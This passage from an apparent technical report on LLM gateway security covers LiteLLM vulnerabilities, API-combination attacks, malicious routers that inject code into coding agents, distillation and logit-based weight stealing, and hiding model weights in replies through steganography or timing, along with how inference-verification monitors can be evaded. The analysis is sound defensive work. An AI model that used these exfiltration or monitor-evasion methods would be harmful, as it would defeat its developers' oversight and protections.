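Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that together let the holder of a default, low-privilege account become an administrator and run code on the server. The first, CVE-2026-47101, arose because LiteLLM stored caller-supplied permissions without checking whether the caller was entitled to them. Obsidian rated the whole chain 9.9 out of 10. A release on 2 May completed the fixes.

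The specification's final rule refuses anything that no earlier rule permits. This prevents many such mistakes if the gateway applies the rule in one place, before any function runs. A programmer who adds a function but forgets to write a rule for it then finds that nobody can use it. If each function contains its own check instead, forgetting the check leaves the function open to everyone.

The team also has to test the permissions on the running system. Five calls and six kinds of caller make only 30 combinations, so the team can try every one after each release. A gateway with few calls can still check permissions incorrectly. If the example gateway failed to verify the signatures on HALT orders, any customer could stop the model.

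Least privilege reduces the damage when a check is missing. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz gained root access, which gives full control of a machine, and found a separate route to cloud credentials. An attacker who took over a gateway that had neither root access nor a route to cloud credentials would still have to find a way into the rest of the company's systems.

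### The confused deputy

A privileged program may use its powers to do something its caller could not do directly. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a case at a company whose customers shared its computers. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a system directory. A user asked it to save output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no instruction to use the user's rights when saving the user's output.

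LiteLLM sends requests on a caller's behalf with the company's provider key attached. If the caller can choose the destination, LiteLLM may send the key to the caller's own server. Its programmers knew of this danger and blocked two fields that could hold an address, but a third field could contain the same setting. This flaw, CVE-2026-59823, received a severity score of only 5.3, although it exposed the credentials that the gateway was supposed to protect.

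The maintainers fixed that field in April. In August they published another flaw, CVE-2026-84377, which again let any user with an account redirect a request and receive the provider's key. According to the maintainers, whom Crosley quotes, the check used an incomplete list of forbidden settings and did not look inside nested fields. The April fix had only added to that list. A list of permitted fields, like the example gateway's, would have rejected the unexpected settings in both cases.

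The safest remedy is to prevent the caller from supplying an address. AEGIS, the router that Xie and colleagues designed, lets its host choose only from destinations that auditors can see. If a customer needs a new destination, an operator can add both the destination and its credential through the management interface, so that the gateway never sends one provider's key to another.

The example gateway avoids this flaw but can still act as a deputy. It can read every registered test set, but each customer may use only some of them. If the gateway checked only that a customer could call EVALUATE, the customer could name a competitor's test set and learn how the model scored on it. EVALUATE's specification therefore requires permission for both the call and the named set.

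### Permitted calls with a forbidden combined effect

A caller may obtain a secret through several requests even if every request is valid and every reply follows its specification. Researchers studied this problem in security modules years before anyone put a gateway in front of a language model.

#### Keys in security modules

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant computer that stores cryptographic keys, often for a bank. Outside programs can send it requests to use a key but should never receive the key itself. When the bank has to move a key, the module first wraps it, which means encrypting it under another key.

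Bond and Anderson, in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (2001), describe attacks that use only the module's permitted commands. One concerns the key for a new cash machine. The bank divides the key into two parts and gives them to different people, so that neither knows the whole. The module combines the parts with an operation called exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ:

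key = part<sub>1</sub> ⊕ part<sub>2</sub>

The module did not require the parts to be different. Combining a part with itself gives part<sub>1</sub> ⊕ part<sub>1</sub> = 0, a key of all zeros that anybody can guess. Another permitted command wrapped the bank's PIN key under a cash machine's key. Once the module had wrapped the PIN key under the all-zero key, anybody could unwrap it and calculate customers' PINs. The module's physical protection did not prevent the attack, and each command worked as its designers intended.

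A similar conflict appeared in PKCS#11, a standard interface for security modules and smaller devices such as smartcards. Some devices allowed the same key *k* both to wrap other keys and to decrypt ordinary data. The decryption command could not tell a wrapped key from any other encrypted data, so the two commands cancelled each other out:

decrypt(*k*, wrap(*k*, secret)) = secret

Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues tested commercial devices for such combinations in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (2010). Their program, Tookan, worked out which functions a device supported and built a state-machine model of them. A model checker searched the model for sequences of calls that revealed a protected key, and Tookan tried any such sequences on the real device. Nine of the 17 devices were vulnerable, and the other eight offered severely restricted functions.

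This is good evidence for smaller interfaces, although customers who need the missing functions may not accept such a device. Bortolozzo and colleagues also showed an alternative to removing functions by writing a secure configuration for a software version of a device, without adding new cryptography to the standard. The general remedy is to give each key a fixed role when the device creates or imports it, and to forbid combinations of roles that undo each other. For example, a key that wraps other keys should never be able to decrypt data, even after someone exports and reimports it.

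#### The same fault in EVALUATE

EVALUATE's rounded total is meant to hide the result for each question. But suppose operators register two test sets. The first has 200 questions, and the second has the same 200 plus one more. If EVALUATE returned exact totals, the caller could subtract one from the other:

total(second set) − total(first set) = result of the extra question

Totals of 183 and 184 would show that the model answered the extra question correctly, and two totals of 183 would show that it did not. The model gives the same answers in both runs because EVALUATE switches off random word choice.

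Rounding to a whole percentage hides some of these differences, but not all:

| Correct answers to the first 200 questions | Score for the first set | Score for the second set if the extra answer is wrong | Score for the second set if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 | 92 | 91 | 92 |
| 184 | 92 | 92 | 92 |

If adding one question to a test set lowers the score from 92 to 91, the caller knows that the model got that question wrong. A score that stays at 92 doesn't show whether the answer was right. When the set grows from 200 to 201 questions, a wrong answer lowers the score whenever the model got an odd number of the first 200 right, so the caller can detect about half of all wrong answers.

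The attack uses two of the ten calls allowed each day and breaks none of the invariants in the specification. Each reply depends only on its own rounded total. The fault is in the choice of test sets and can arise without bad faith. For example, an evaluator might ask operators to add a forgotten question, or two customers might register different editions of the same test and later compare their scores.

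The remedy is another invariant, which operators enforce when they register a set. For any test sets *S* and *T* and any question *q*:

*q* ∈ *S* and *q* ∈ *T* ⟹ *S* = *T*

No question may appear in two different sets. Requiring only that each pair of sets differ by at least 200 questions would be too weak, because a caller could use two non-overlapping sets of 200 and a third containing all 400 questions plus one more. If the totals were exact, the caller could subtract the first two from the third to get the result for the extra question. Rounding the totals would not reliably hide it.

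If the sets share no questions, no calculation on their totals can isolate a single question, because every such calculation treats all the questions within a set alike. Extreme scores are still informative. For example, a score of 100 on a set of 200 questions means the model got at most one wrong, but that follows from the total the developer agreed to disclose.

The management interface can compare hashes to find exact copies of a question, but an operator still has to look for reworded copies, because the model will probably answer both versions alike. The rule should also cover sets that operators have retired and earlier versions of the model, since a new version often gives the same answers as the old one. This makes corrections laborious, because an evaluator who wants to add one question to a test that callers have already run needs 200 new questions as well.

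### Values that change between check and use

If a program checks a value and later reads it again to use it, the value may have changed in between. An attacker who controls where the value is stored can supply a harmless value for the check and then replace it with a harmful one before the second read.

The divided gateway described earlier could have this fault, because its format checks run in a process outside the enclave, and an intruder who controls that process can change a request after it is checked. The same can happen with memory that the enclave shares with its host. The enclave might read a message's length, find it acceptable, and then read a larger length when it copies the message.

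To prevent this, the trusted side should copy the whole request into its own memory once, then check and use only that copy. Copying large requests takes some time, but without the copy, the host could change a request after the check.

Two parts of a program can also interpret an unchanged request differently. Vulners' *CVE-2026-49468* describes a flaw in how LiteLLM read the host header, the part of a web request that names the server. Under certain conditions, the permission check examined one route while LiteLLM ran the function at another. A caller could then pass the check for a permitted function and reach a forbidden one. To prevent this, the gateway should interpret the request once and use that result both to check permission and to select the function.

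A smaller interface would limit the harm from this mistake. A customer who passed the check for GENERATE and reached HALT would still need two signatures, and could not reach the settings if those settings were on another machine. The mistake could still happen, because even a gateway with five calls has to work out which call a request names.

EVALUATE is open to a slower version of the problem because its runs last up to 20 minutes. If an operator replaces a test set but keeps its name just after the gateway accepts a request, the customer might receive a score for questions it has no permission to use. The gateway can record a hash of the set when it accepts the request and run exactly that version.

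### False replies from an untrusted host

A program inside an enclave still relies on the host for services such as storage and network connections. Programmers usually assume that the operating system is trustworthy, so their programs may check input from callers but accept whatever the operating system returns.

In *Iago Attacks* (2013), Checkoway and Shacham showed that a hostile operating system can take control of a program by giving false replies to its requests, even when the program's memory is hidden from the operating system. In one attack, the program asks for a new block of memory, and the operating system returns the address of memory the program is already using. The program then writes new data there, overwriting its own records.

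#### Flaws at the enclave boundary

Most programmers who build enclaves rely on a runtime, supporting software that is meant to check everything crossing the enclave's boundary. Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues examined eight open-source runtimes in *A Tale of Two Worlds* (2019) and found 35 flaws in these checks. The flaws affected products from Intel, Microsoft and Google, and some let the researchers extract secret keys.

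Many of the vulnerabilities involve addresses supplied by the host. The host may tell the enclave where to write a result, and the enclave must check that the whole area lies outside its own memory. If it checks only the first byte, the end of the result could overwrite a secret. Van Bulck and colleagues found that even Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, did not prevent all such problems, because the mistakes occurred where Rust code handled data from outside the enclave.

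Researchers then built tools to look for these faults automatically. *COIN Attacks* (Khandaker and colleagues, 2020) tested ten open-source enclave projects and found 52 vulnerabilities. *Pandora* (Alder, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) examined 11 runtimes and found 200 new vulnerable places in the code and 69 already known. These counts are not directly comparable, since one mistake can affect several places in a program. Still, finding so many new vulnerable places five years after the first survey suggests that manual review of these boundaries misses many faults.

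Each reply from the host needs its own check, so a narrow interface helps by leaving fewer replies to check. Designers can let the host return only numbers and text of limited length, never memory addresses, and can reject any value outside the expected range. Some false replies will still pass every format check. For example, a host that reports the wrong time could make an old lease look fresh and keep the model running after HALT, so the loader described earlier needs a clock the host cannot set.

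#### Malicious routers

False replies can also harm the caller. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) described the four router attacks that AEGIS blocks and looked for them in real routers. They bought access to 28 routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley, who describes the full method, reports that they sent an isolated coding agent's requests through each router, ran every command that came back, and watched the result. They also passed the routers planted credentials that nobody had a legitimate reason to use.

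| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into replies | 1 | 8 |
| Inserted it only under chosen conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency account | 0 | 1 |

The two routers in the second row are also among the eight in the first. One changed no replies during its first 50 requests, so a customer who tested it with ten would have found nothing wrong. The other changed replies only when the agent could run commands without a person's approval and was working on a project in one of two programming languages.

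The nine routers that inserted code make up about 2% of the sample. This is a minimum for the routers tested, because others may insert code only under conditions that the tests didn't meet. It doesn't estimate the rate for all routers, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it excluded services that companies arrange privately. The paid sample is too small to show that paying makes a customer safer. Even if it had been random, one bad router in 28 would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%.

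An honest router may also pass requests to a dishonest one. To study this, Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoy routers, which other people's services began to use. The decoys received traffic from 440 coding sessions, including 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval. The users had chosen only the first router in the chain and could not see the rest.

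Customers can only partly defend themselves. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that allows downloads and software installations only from approved lists. It blocked every attack in their artificial test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. An attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time, for example by putting the harmful program on an approved site. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that customers' own safeguards reduced the risk but did not remove it.

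Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign their replies, so that a customer's program can detect changes before it runs a command. They found no major provider that did so. A signature on the reply would not stop a router from reading passwords in the request. AEGIS addresses both problems by keeping the text from the router's operator, but the customer has to choose a router that uses it.

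### Compromised dependencies

A dependency is code that a program uses but somebody else wrote. Once it runs inside the gateway, it usually has the same powers as the gateway's own code and can read credentials without making an improper request.

On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled an official one. PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes. The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used while building releases. The attacker apparently obtained publishing credentials and uploaded the packages directly, without changing LiteLLM's public source code.

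Estimates of the damage are uncertain. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports 434,000 affected software pipelines, about nine times the 47,000 installs that Crosley mentions. The larger number may include pipelines that used LiteLLM but never installed a malicious version.

Customers who used the official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole gateway, were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies, meaning it specified the exact version of each one. Pinning keeps a new release out of a program until somebody chooses it.

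#### A malicious release with a genuine signature

After March, LiteLLM's maintainers built a new release system with isolated environments and stronger checks, and began to sign their Docker images. On 21 October, that system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM (2026) reports in its incident log that this version also stole credentials and could load tools for running commands remotely. It reached both PyPI and the container registries, which distribute Docker images.

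A signature shows which system released a program, so a customer who checked this signature would have found nothing wrong. In November the maintainers switched to signing without a stored key. This leaves no key to steal, but attackers who control the release system could still use it to sign their code. Independent rebuilding, the remedy given earlier for a compromised build machine, would reveal code that the release system added, but reviewers could still miss a harmful line in the source.

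Using fewer dependencies gives attackers fewer ways in. In May, an attacker published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package. LiteLLM sends requests to Mistral's models directly instead of using that package, so its *Security Update* on the attack told customers that they did not need to do anything. However, LiteLLM's maintainers have to write and review the connection code themselves.

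The developer can also restrict the gateway's outgoing connections. The example gateway needs to reach the protected core, its log store and the customers whose requests it answers. If the network blocked every other destination, malware like the March version could still collect credentials but would have trouble sending them to the attacker.

Waiting before installing a new release would have avoided both attacks, since the maintainers or PyPI withdrew each malicious version the same day. But waiting is risky when a release fixes a flaw. A company that stayed on version 1.82.6 avoided the malware in March but remained vulnerable to CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823. Attackers exploited the SQL injection flaw within days of its becoming public. A developer could wait a week before installing ordinary releases and have staff review security fixes immediately, but that review is feasible only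 if the gateway has few enough dependencies for someone to read the changes.

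## Information that leaks through permitted calls

Even if the developer fixed every flaw described so far, the gateway would still disclose information, because it has to send out answers. A customer who obeys every rule can learn about the model by collecting its answers. An intruder who has taken over the model server can hide stolen data in replies that pass every check.

| Route | Who can use it | What it yields |
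|---|---|---|
| Copying behaviour | A customer who collects many answers | A different model that answers in a similar way |
| Recovering parameters | A customer who receives detailed numbers with the answers | Some of the actual weights |
| Hiding weights in replies | An intruder on the model server, with an accomplice outside | All the weights, given enough time |
| Side channels | Anyone who can watch or time the traffic | Customers' texts or facts about the model, and the weights too if an intruder helps |

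A defense against one kind of leak often does not stop another. For example, withholding token probabilities does not hinder a customer who only wants the text.

### Copying behaviour

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same with someone else's model if it obtains enough answers.

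Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns against the company's Claude models and attributes the campaigns to three Chinese AI companies. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against set criteria, and "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions |
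| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

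All these figures come from Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It published an approximation of one prompt, but not the account records that would let an outsider check the attributions. It also competes with these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. The counts do not measure how much the answers improved anyone's model.

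The totals, if roughly right, show why a limit on each account does little to prevent copying. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, so a lifetime limit of 1,000 requests would not have stopped the average account, but it would have cut off many honest customers. A quota restrains a copier only if the developer can tell that many accounts belong to the same customer.

Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts and for many variations on one prompt, and shares technical indicators with other developers. It has tightened verification for educational, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. It is also working on ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers, but reports no results.

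In the example gateway, a copier might target CLASSIFY in particular. It could submit a million comments, keep the labels and train an imitation of the safety filter. The copier could then test hostile texts on the imitation in private and send the gateway only those that passed. The developer can cap the number of labels and look for callers whose texts cluster around the line between "allowed" and "prohibited", since an honest publisher's comments would mostly fall well on the allowed side.

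### Recovering weights from detailed answers

CLASSIFY returns only a label partly because of an attack described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). The attack recovered some of the weights of OpenAI's models through the company's public API, with its permission.

The attack depends on the last step of a language model, which turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. The model does this by multiplying the list by a matrix of weights, *W*:

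scores = *W* × internal numbers

The list of internal numbers is much shorter than the list of scores, so the scores cannot vary independently. In LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, the lists have lengths *h* = 8,192 and *l* = 32,000, respectively.

Suppose a tiny model has two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, and three tokens with the scores *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. It might produce the scores (2, 3, 5) for one prompt and (4, 1, 5) for another. Anyone who saw enough of these lists would notice that the third score is always the sum of the other two. This pattern reveals that the model has two internal numbers, along with a fact about *W*. For a real model, the same algebra reveals *h*, and *W* up to an unknown change of coordinates.

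OpenAI returned log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for only a few of the most likely tokens, not the full list of scores. A separate setting, logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to keep a word out of the text. A caller could use the two features together to bring any token into the returned group and work out its score. Each feature had a legitimate use, like the commands of the security modules described earlier, and the leak came mainly from combining the two.

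| OpenAI model | Cost of finding *h* | Cost of recovering *W* |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that *h* is 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Carlini and colleagues did not recover *W* for the two gpt-3.5 models and withheld their sizes at OpenAI's request. In separate work, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

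The recovered layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B it holds about 262 million (8,192 × 32,000) of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the other layers, because the steps between them are not simple multiplications. They also saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer, although *h* helps an outsider estimate a model's total size. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other isolated components that researchers have extracted, such as the decoding algorithm, which chooses each token from the probabilities.

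Finlayson and colleagues point out that customers can use the same leak to detect some kinds of unannounced change to a model, or to identify which model produced an answer. A gateway that withholds the scores prevents these checks, so its customers depend more on ATTEST.

#### What the providers changed

The team told the affected providers about the attack in December 2023. According to its online summary, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of log probabilities and logit bias in the same request. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack did not work on its models.

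The restriction made the attack more expensive without ruling it out. Carlini and colleagues found it about ten times cheaper with both features than with one. They also considered other defences:

- Replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens blocks the attack and keeps some of the feature's uses.
- Adding noise to the scores can block it too, but makes the scores less useful to everyone.
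- Limiting the number of biased requests for each prompt requires a record of all customers' requests, because an attacker could spread the work over several accounts.

GENERATE returns no scores, accepts no bias, and has no settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. Carlini and colleagues warn that unrestricted randomness settings could reveal scores over many requests.

### Stolen weights in ordinary replies

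An intruder who controls the model server already has the weights but still needs to get them out. They can hide the weights in innocent-looking replies, a technique called steganography. For example, a summary could say that a contract "ends" in May to encode a 0, or that it "expires" in May to encode a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account can then read off the bits. Each reply still reaches the gateway as valid text with a valid status code.

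A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log<sub>2</sub>(100,000) bits, or about 17. An intruder who used all of them would turn the reply into gibberish, which a simple filter could catch, so a careful intruder would hide far less. A defence that has to work even when every filter fails should still assume the full limit.

#### Capping the outbound rate

NIST's general catalogue of security controls includes SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", which requires organisations to stop data from leaving without permission and to test regularly whether it can. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware cap on the rate at which data can leave a Weight Enclave, the group of machines that handles the weights.

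The cap does not depend on recognising an attack. It assumes that the weights are much larger than all the output that has to leave, and the draft calls for other controls where that is untrue. The draft gives no figure for the cap, so each organisation has to choose one low enough that stealing its model would take longer than a thief would accept.

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters of one byte each, or 1 TB in all. It serves 10,000 streams of text at once, each at 50 tokens a second. With 17 bits per token, the streams can carry:

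10,000 × 50 × 17 = 8.5 million bits per second ≈ 1.06 MB/s

At that rate 1 TB leaves in about 941,000 seconds, or 11 days. A cap lengthens the theft but also reduces the service:

| Outbound cap | Time to move 1 TB | Streams that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.06 MB/s | 11 days | 10,000 |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | 941 |
| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | 94 |
| 1 kB/s | 32 years | 9 |

Tightening the cap tenfold makes theft take ten times as long, but it also cuts the number of streams to a tenth. Ninety-four streams might be enough for a research team inside the company, but not for a public service with thousands of customers.

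Even these figures are somewhat optimistic for the developer. They assume that replies leave as tightly packed token numbers. If each token leaves as plain text of about four bytes, a cap of 10 kB/s allows only 50 streams. A thief might also accept a compressed model, which at half a byte per weight would take 1.6 years to extract instead of 3.2. If two sites each hold a copy of the weights under separate caps, an intruder in both can take half from each, which again halves the time. The developer should therefore set one cap for all copies combined.

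Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to make better use of the limited capacity. Systems that exchange a lot of data can run together inside the enclave, and the enclave can send out summarised results instead of raw ones. It can also remove a model's written reasoning before an answer leaves. If a model writes 900 tokens of reasoning for every 100 tokens of answer, this makes room for ten times as many answers. The strongest model can send out only an outline of an experiment, which weaker models outside then carry out.

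A bandwidth cap cannot protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes long, so it passes through a 10 kB/s link in about 3 milliseconds. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key to decrypt them.

### Checking replies against a trusted copy

A public service cannot reduce its streams to 94, but it can try to reduce the number of bits an intruder can hide in each token. Inference verification does this by running the model again on a trusted server and checking that it would have produced the same reply.

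A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. A trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same token. If an intruder has replaced "ends" with "expires" to send a bit, the two servers' outputs will differ.

Even honest servers sometimes produce different outputs from the same input. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ very slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and a busy server may add numbers in a different order from an idle one. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one is chosen. Because the verifier has to tolerate such mismatches, an intruder can use them to hide leaked information.

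Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured how much room this leaves. In their experiments, only about 2% of tokens were close enough to a tie for rounding to matter. If an intruder could choose freely between two tokens at those points and nowhere else, each token would carry on average:

0.02 × log<sub>2</sub>(2) = 0.02 bits

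This is a simplified model. For their main results, they estimated how likely each token was under honest rounding and counted the tokens that the verifier would accept. The method sorts tokens into three classes:

- safe, if honest rounding could plausibly have produced the token
- suspicious, if it probably could not, but the token was still among the model's likeliest choices
- dangerous, if it probably could not and the token was not among those choices

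The tests covered four open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B) on 500 prompts with replies of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, so theft would take at least 200 times as long. The method was slightly less effective on prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, with a rate below 10<sup>−2</sup> (1%) in the abstract and 10<sup>−2</sup>% (0.01%) in the introduction. The rate applies to each token, so an honest reply of 500 tokens would produce about five false alarms at 1%. At 0.01%, only about one such reply in twenty would contain any.

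In the 1 TB example, a 200-fold reduction would lengthen extraction from 11 days to about six years, with all 10,000 streams still running. The 10 kB/s cap gives 3.2 years with 94 streams. This comparison extrapolates a long way, since the largest model tested had 30 billion parameters. The cap slows any intruder, whereas verification slows only those who want to avoid detection, unless the gateway holds each reply until the verifier approves it. Without that hold, an intruder who doesn't care about detection could use the full 1.06 MB/s and take about 92 GB, or 9% of the model, in one day.

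Verifying a reply takes less compute than generating it a second time, because the verifier already has the whole reply and can check every position in one pass instead of producing the tokens one by one. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this is at least three to five times more efficient than generating text. The verifier can also check only a random sample of replies. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

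#### What verification assumes

Rinberg and colleagues rely on several assumptions, each of which somebody has to make true:

- The verification server runs the correct code and does not itself leak the weights.
- A secure log records every request, reply and seed.
- The intruder cannot predict or influence which replies the server will check.
- No reply leaves the data centre unless it matches a logged request.
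- The intruder has no side channel.
- The intruder cannot choose the random numbers.

The paper is unclear about whether outsiders can choose the random seed. Its main text allows them to, but an appendix assumes that they cannot, because someone who could pick favourable random numbers could send a message without changing any likelihoods. GENERATE avoids the problem by having no field for a seed.

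The method also does nothing against distillation, because a copier's answers are exactly what the model should have produced.

#### Combining evidence from many replies

Rinberg and colleagues left open how a developer should turn token scores into an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest rule, sounding an alarm at the first dangerous token. On four models, the rule raised a false alarm on nearly every honest stream of 250 replies. It also missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed.

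The intruder in that test chose only among the model's most likely tokens, which the method never labels worse than suspicious. But honest sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token, and the method labels that token dangerous if rounding makes the trusted copy give a different result.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a running tally. For each reply, the monitor records whether it contains a mismatch that rounding would not easily explain. Tests on honest traffic first establish an upper estimate, *q*, of how often this happens innocently. The tally starts at 1, and after each reply the monitor multiplies it by:

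1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The weight λ depends only on earlier replies. With *q* = 0.1 and λ = 2, for example, a mismatch multiplies the tally by 2.8 and a clean reply multiplies it by 0.8. If honest replies contain mismatches exactly 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the tally has no tendency to grow, but a steady excess of mismatches makes it climb.

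The full monitor averages seven tallies, each with a different standard for what rounding can explain, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, provided that later traffic resembles the traffic used to set it up. A new kind of customer or a change to the server software could break that condition.

The monitor caught every stream from the intruder without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knew the seed could restrict the changes to near-ties, and detection then depended on the model. The monitor caught every stream that carried about 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030. Honest mismatches were more common on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which made the intruder's changes harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues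 made their 1,000 test streams by resampling a limited set of replies, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be with 1,000 independent streams.

At 0.030 bits per token, 10,000 streams would take about 17 years to leak 1 TB. But leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 replies of 500 tokens. Neither verification nor a cap can reliably keep a key secret once an intruder can read it.

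### Side channels

The defences so far leave side channels open, because encryption usually hides neither the size of a message nor its timing.

CLASSIFY leaks information through the length of its labels. "Allowed" and "unclear" have seven letters each, while "restricted" and "prohibited" have ten, so someone watching the encrypted connection can tell whether the filter objected to a comment without decrypting anything. The specification can remove this leak by replacing the words with one-digit codes.

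GENERATE is harder to fix because it streams its reply one token at a time, so the message sizes reveal the token lengths, as they do with AEGIS.

Shared hardware creates further leaks. Carlini and colleagues cite 2020 work by Wei and others, who showed that an attacker on the same server as a model can recover the sizes of all its hidden layers. A server may also cache its calculations for the opening of a text and reuse them when another request begins the same way, which makes the second reply faster. If all customers share the cache, a rival of the publishing firm could guess the opening of a contract, submit it and learn from the speed of the reply whether somebody had recently sent the same text.

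An intruder inside the system can deliberately send data through timing, by either sending each token promptly or delaying it by a few milliseconds, which adds one bit per token. Ten thousand streams would then carry 500,000 bits, or 62.5 kB, per second, and 1 TB would leave in 185 days. Verification would not detect this, because every token would be correct, so Rinberg and colleagues have to assume that no side channels exist. A cap does not count the delays either, but it keeps this leak small by limiting the number of tokens. With 94 streams, delays would add only about 6% to what the cap already allows.

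#### Padding, batching and separate caches

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: adding filler so that messages have the same size | Hides the length of each token or label | Padding every four-byte token to 16 bytes makes the text four times as large | Timing and the total length of the reply |
| Batching: sending tokens in groups | With 50 tokens per message, an observer sees one size per second instead of 50 | The reader waits up to a second for each group | The size of each group |
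| Cache separation: giving each customer a separate cache | One customer cannot detect another's texts | The server repeats work that customers could have shared | Leaks between people who use the same account |

Padding and batching work better together. Fifty tokens of about four bytes make a group of roughly 200 bytes, and the group's length varies proportionally much less than a single token's. Padding each group to 300 bytes adds about 50% to the traffic instead of 300%, and any text that doesn't fit can wait for the next group. But padding the data before it reaches a 10 kB/s cap reduces the number of plain-text streams from 50 to 33. The developer can add the padding after the cap, but only if a trusted program there handles the readable text.

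Sending the groups at fixed intervals hides most delays from an observer, but an intruder's accomplice who decrypts the messages can still see which ones contain only filler. To hide the delays from the accomplice too, the gateway would have to finish the whole reply before releasing any of it. At 50 tokens a second, a customer would then wait ten seconds for the first word of a 500-token answer. A person reading a chat might not accept that wait, but it would not matter for the publishing firm's software, which files summaries overnight.

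Separate caches add the most computation when many customers send the same text. If 1,000 customers begin their requests with the same 2,000-token instructions, a system with a shared cache processes those 2,000 tokens once, while a system with separate caches processes two million. The developer can avoid much of this extra computation by sharing cached results only for the text that it adds to the start of every request. A caller learns nothing about other customers from a fast response to that text, because every request contains it.

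## Auditing the interface

An audit of the example gateway tests whether the running system keeps to its specification. The auditor works in this order:

1. Fix the claim to test.
2. List every call and other input that can reach the running system.
3. Compare the list with the specification.
4. Read the code that the claim depends on.
5. Test that code.
6. Show that the running program is the one the auditor read.
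7. State what nobody examined.

An auditor who starts by reading code sees only what the developer hands over, and may never learn about a second route to the model.

### A claim that can fail

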